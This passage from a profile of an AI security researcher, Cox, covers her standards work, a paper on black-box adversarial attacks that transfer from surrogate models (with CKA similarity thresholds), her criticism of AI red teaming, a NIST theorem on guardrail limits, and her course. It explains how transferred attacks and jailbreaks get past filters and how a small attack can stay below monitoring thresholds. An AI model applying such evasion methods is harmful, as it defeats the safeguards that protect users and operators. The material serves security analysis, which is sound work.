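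The project has an official liaison with the standards bodies, which lets it submit material to their committees. OWASP say the project contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance standard on AI security, but they don't say how much of that text survived. The project has also contributed to ISO/IEC 27091, on AI privacy. Van der Veer works on all three standards, and the EU member states elected him co-editor in CEN and CENELEC. He is well placed to carry text from the guide into a draft, but he can't decide alone what stays in, because national standards bodies comment and vote on drafts, and the committee revises the text in between. One of the project's 2026 workstreams was to bring its research for the European standard back into the guide.

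The "pr" in prEN 18282 marks it as a draft, and OWASP still described it as a draft on its home page in November 2026. Following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only after the committee finishes it and the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

Cox's profiles say she took part in this work, but not in what capacity. SANS call her a contributor to "international standards including EU AI Act technical requirements", and Infosecurity Magazine say she gave technical advice on engineering standards and on requirements for the Act. Neither says which requirements she worked on, or whether any concerned testing. Her credited work on testing was for the guide. Some of what she wrote there may have been in the 70 pages, and could have reached the draft that way without her sitting on any committee.

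The contributors' page credits 17 people with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, but not Cox. Her absence is weak evidence that she was no longer involved, because the review is also missing from the entries for van der Veer, Salhotra and Karimi, who were all leading the project.

Cox's GitHub profile also lists NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that advises on ways to measure and improve AI safety. NIST launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 members, which were companies, universities and other organisations that signed a research agreement with NIST. Cox would normally have taken part through one of these members, but her profile doesn't identify which one.

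## Criticism of AI red teaming, and work as researcher and trainer, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Cox published a paper with Niklas Bunzel, the evasion-attack specialist from the AI Exchange, who works at the German security institute Fraunhofer SIT. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a way for a company to test a model before release against attacks developed on a different model. The paper became the technical basis for Cox's public criticism of AI red teaming, which usually means sending a model many hostile prompts to see which ones make it misbehave.

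### Attacks that transfer

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the target model, but can develop the attack on a surrogate, another model that has learned the same task, and then try it on the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to draw the boundaries between categories in similar places. This tendency for attacks to work across models is called transferability. Suppose a student who has never seen a bank's cheque-reading software builds a digit reader at home, and both systems tell a 1 from a 7 mainly by the top stroke. A smudge there that fools the student's reader will probably fool the bank's too.

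Cox and Bunzel argue that existing tests mostly miss this risk. Benchmarks such as RobustBench attack a model directly with a fixed set of strong attacks, but a real attacker could use any of countless surrogates. To cover them all, a tester would have to find every adversarial subspace, or connected region of inputs that make a model fail, that the target shares with any possible surrogate. Trying every input is infeasible, because even a small grey image of 784 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each, has about 10^1888 versions.

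Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that a problem in defending even a simple classifier against planted outliers is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case exactly. The proof concerns data poisoning and their method is for evasion attacks, so the proof supports their argument only by analogy. They don't need it, because the input space is already too large to test completely.

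They describe the shared regions as having about 25 dimensions. The figure comes from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who counted the independent directions in which a small change to an input causes an error. Under a simplified model of the network, the number of directions is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

Here d is the number of values in the input, and α is the fraction of the most damaging direction's effect that a change needs to cause an error. There are 25 directions when α is 0.2 and 4 when α is 0.5.

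Tramèr and colleagues got their figure of 25 from a single pair of small, simple, fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Neither was a language model. On average, they found 44.28 directions that fooled the first network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. With two convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, the averages fell to 15.18 and 2.24. Attacks still transferred, since random changes from the region fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

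Cox credits the figure to the 2017 paper but writes of "the twenty-five dimensional adversarial subspace" as if it were a general property of AI. She also told GlobalDots that every model is very vulnerable to transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues, however, built a variant of the digit collection on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. They concluded that defenders might be able to block transferred attacks even on models still vulnerable to direct ones.

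### Choosing which models to test with

Since nobody can map the shared regions, Cox and Bunzel use the similarity between networks as a substitute. They measure it with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA). The tester feeds the same inputs to both networks and records, for each network, how alike its internal responses are for every pair of inputs. This gives two tables, K and L, and

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

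HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two tables vary together, and the division puts the score between 0 and 1. Two networks will score high if each responds similarly to a 1 and a 7 but very differently to an 8, even if one network has ten times as many units as the other. The tester needs access to the target's internal responses, which the target's owner has, so the method suits a resilience test before release.

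A surrogate much like the target probably shares many of its weaknesses, while an unlike one might reveal others. Two nearly identical surrogates would mostly test the same ground twice. Cox and Bunzel therefore recommend more than two surrogates, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or more against the target and at least one scoring about 0.35 or less. Suppose a team has five candidates:

| Candidate | CKA to the target | Group |
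|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | High similarity |
| B | 0.55 | High similarity |
| C | 0.46 | Neither |
| D | 0.41 | Neither |
| E | 0.33 | Low similarity |

A, B and E satisfy the rule. Cox and Bunzel add that five or more surrogates would give better statistics. This team could reach five by including C and D, which the rule doesn't forbid, or by training more models that score near the ends.

Suppose 40 of 100 attacks developed on A also fool the target, as do 35 from B and 20 from E. The team then knows that even an attacker with a poor copy of its model has a fair chance of success, and it might retrain the model or choose another design. To estimate the risk from surrogates it has not tried, the team would need the last part of the method, a regression-based estimator, which Cox and Bunzel don't specify. They also report no new experiment, so there is no evidence yet that three surrogates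 chosen this way expose more faults than three chosen at random.

The thresholds come from an earlier experiment. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional image networks and found scores from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The thresholds, 0.35 and 0.55, are each two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about one pair in forty would score 0.55 or higher, and about as few would score 0.35 or lower. A team that compared its model with a couple of dozen ready-made networks could easily find none beyond one of the thresholds. Cox and Bunzel do tell teams to adjust the numbers to their own field.

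A bigger problem is that Klause and Bunzel found no consistent link between similarity and transfer. They trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates from the similarity scores and the networks' sizes. For targeted black-box attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong answer, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate. But these attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on average, with little variation between networks. For the two attack methods whose success varied most, where a prediction would have been most useful, the tree did worse than guessing the average. Cox and Bunzel cite this experiment as demonstrating that CKA works for estimating the success of black-box attacks, but only part of its results support that claim.

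### The case against AI red teaming

In public, Cox also starts from the fact that nobody can list every input that makes a model fail. A month before the paper, she called the attack surface "effectively infinite" in *250 Seconds To Breach* (Cox, 2025). She told GlobalDots that a conventional penetration tester, by contrast, can find nearly all the attacks that matter to a system.

That contrast is too sharp, because ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone can try, and some conventional flaws have no general fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The paper treats the difference as one of degree, since unpatchable flaws are the exception in ordinary software, while over a decade of research on defending against altered images has made little progress.

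Cox next argues that if the attacks are endless, finding and blocking some of them provides no meaningful security. *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (Cox, 2026) calls current AI red teaming "worthless security theater". An endless supply of attacks doesn't imply this. Suppose a tester sends 2,000 prompts to a bank's chatbot and 30 of them reveal other customers' balances. The bank can fix this fault by removing the chatbot's access to those accounts, however many prompts remain untried. The tester still can't conclude that the chatbot is safe against everything else. Cox and Bunzel themselves defend partial testing on similar grounds, writing that testers who can't cover everything can still maximise coverage and raise attackers' costs.

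Cox's criticism is stronger against a vendor who blocks only those 30 prompts, or puts a guardrail (a filter for harmful content) in front of the chatbot, and then calls the chatbot secure. A reworded prompt might get through. She also warns that red teams who publish their prompts give criminals a starting point for new ones. That risk is a good reason to be careful about publishing, but it doesn't make the tests useless.

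Other researchers also find the practice weak. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or planning before the engagement, which are all standard stages of conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. *How (not) to hack AI?*, an abstract from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues, much as Cox does, that research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) needs better threat models and pays too little attention to whether the attacks matter for real safety.

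These critics want to improve AI red teaming, while Cox wants to replace most of it. She told GlobalDots that she would drop the name and call the work AI security testing. Sinha and colleagues would keep the name and merge the two kinds of team, because an attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. They recommend several layers of defence for flaws that nobody can patch, so that an attack takes more resources. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls for teams with a mix of skills that also examine how technical and social problems interact.

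Companies have meanwhile expanded AI red teaming. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak AI agents, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

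Cox proposes writing a threat model and then monitoring the system against thresholds set in advance, an approach she traces to her 2022 architecture. For example, if an airline's chatbot normally approves 40 refunds per 1,000 conversations, the airline could have a person investigate when the figure passes 60. An attack that raised it to 200 would trigger an investigation even if it used a new prompt, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden prompts. But a thief who took only 15 extra refunds per 1,000 conversations would stay below the threshold, and the airline would lose some money to the larger attack before anyone noticed. Since monitoring can also fail against a careful attacker, it is hard to see why Cox considers these gaps acceptable when she considers the gaps in a filter fatal.

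She also supports more testing than her slogans suggest. In the June 2026 newsletter she summarises her position in three steps: build a threat model, design the monitoring from it, and stress-test the monitoring. She told GlobalDots that a team can use the threat model to decide what to test for, so that it doesn't waste money on random prompts. Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

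Cox's claims for the 2025 method have grown since she published it. In May 2026 she wrote that with it, "you can literally map the adversarial subspaces of any AI system". But the paper says that "mapping subspaces is likely infeasible" and proposes the surrogates as a way to work without a map. She was more careful with GlobalDots, saying that testers could begin to find the boundaries but that the number of dimensions makes this difficult.

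The paper's version is correct. The method gives a success rate for each surrogate, but two surrogates could each fool the target with 40 of 100 attacks while exposing completely different faults. Neither rate would show where the failing region ends. "Any AI system" is also too broad, since the thresholds come from image networks, and Cox concedes in the same newsletter that CKA has produced promising results "on some models in certain circumstances".

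### Vassilev's theorem

The title of Cox's June 2026 newsletter refers to work by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, asks whether any set of guardrails can reliably enforce a policy on which prompts a system accepts. He treats the guardrails as a checker, C, which returns 1 only if a statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T for which

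C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

The checker can never verify every truth. This claim adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The proof uses statements like "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could confirm one of these for n = 1,000,000. A program could then go through prompts and proofs until the checker confirms such a statement, and output the prompt it describes. This program needs 20 bits to store n and a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

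Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy is very plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that refuses every prompt, though useless, would let no harmful prompt through.

The experimental evidence is more convincing. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, helped write up the results, so some of the best evidence for Cox's view of guardrails comes from the kind of testing she dismisses.

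Cox claims that the theorem proves her work of the previous four years and that continuous monitoring is "the only way forward". She and Vassilev agree that no finite set of rules will catch every harmful prompt. But Vassilev doesn't discuss adversarial subspaces, surrogate models or her 2022 architecture, and none of the eight works in his December 2025 reference list is by her.

Vassilev contradicts Cox on monitoring. He counts it as a guardrail, including audit trails and anomaly detection, so any limit his theorem puts on guardrails also applies to monitoring. His practical advice is much closer to AI red teaming than to replacing it. He recommends continuing to search for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them, because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

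### The newsletter, the company and the course

Cox makes most of these arguments in her newsletter, *Angles of Attack*, which she describes as being for executives and for technology and policy professionals. It came out about once a week between the 20th edition, on 12 October 2025, and the 55th, on 12 June 2026. Some of the content is for paying subscribers only. By April 2026 the newsletter had more than 2,000 subscribers. Cox told GlobalDots that investors are among her largest groups of readers and that some ask her whether a product works. She also said that an organisation had threatened her in writing over her criticism of AI red teaming, and that she responded by publishing about 15,000 words on the subject.

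She is chief executive and head of research at Bermuda Hundred Strategies, where she specialises in AI, national security and threat modelling, according to her biography for Shostack + Associates. She discussed these subjects, including whether users can correct an AI model after harmful inputs, on National Security Law Today's *Securing AI*, a podcast for national security lawyers. She also told GlobalDots that she had founded a start-up a few months earlier and was building it in secret. She did not name it, so it may be separate from Bermuda Hundred Strategies.

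Cox and Michael Novack, an AI security architect with a background in financial services and insurance, created the Threat Modeling AI Systems course for Shostack + Associates. The 16-hour course runs in person over two days and is for security staff who already know the basics of threat modelling. Participants learn how data pipelines work, how engineers train and deploy models, and how a model's behaviour differs from that of ordinary software, then practise finding threats. The first session was in Washington, DC, in May 2026.

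Novack's announcement for Shostack + Associates is milder than the newsletter. He describes one camp that sees nothing new in AI security and another that wants to replace every existing method, and places the course between them. He writes that much of the work is applying established security practices to data science. He also warns that lists of threats go out of date quickly, so the course focuses on why the threats exist.

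Cox has a financial interest in this dispute because she sells training in the approach that her argument favours. Infosecurity Magazine lists executives, security teams and investors among those she trains. Companies that sell red teaming also have a financial interest, which Cox often mentions. In the June 2026 newsletter, Cox advertises her course as the only "NIST-valid" one in AI threat modelling, above her account of Vassilev's theorem. Vassilev is a NIST scientist, but the paper doesn't assess any course, and the theorem doesn't amount to NIST certification.
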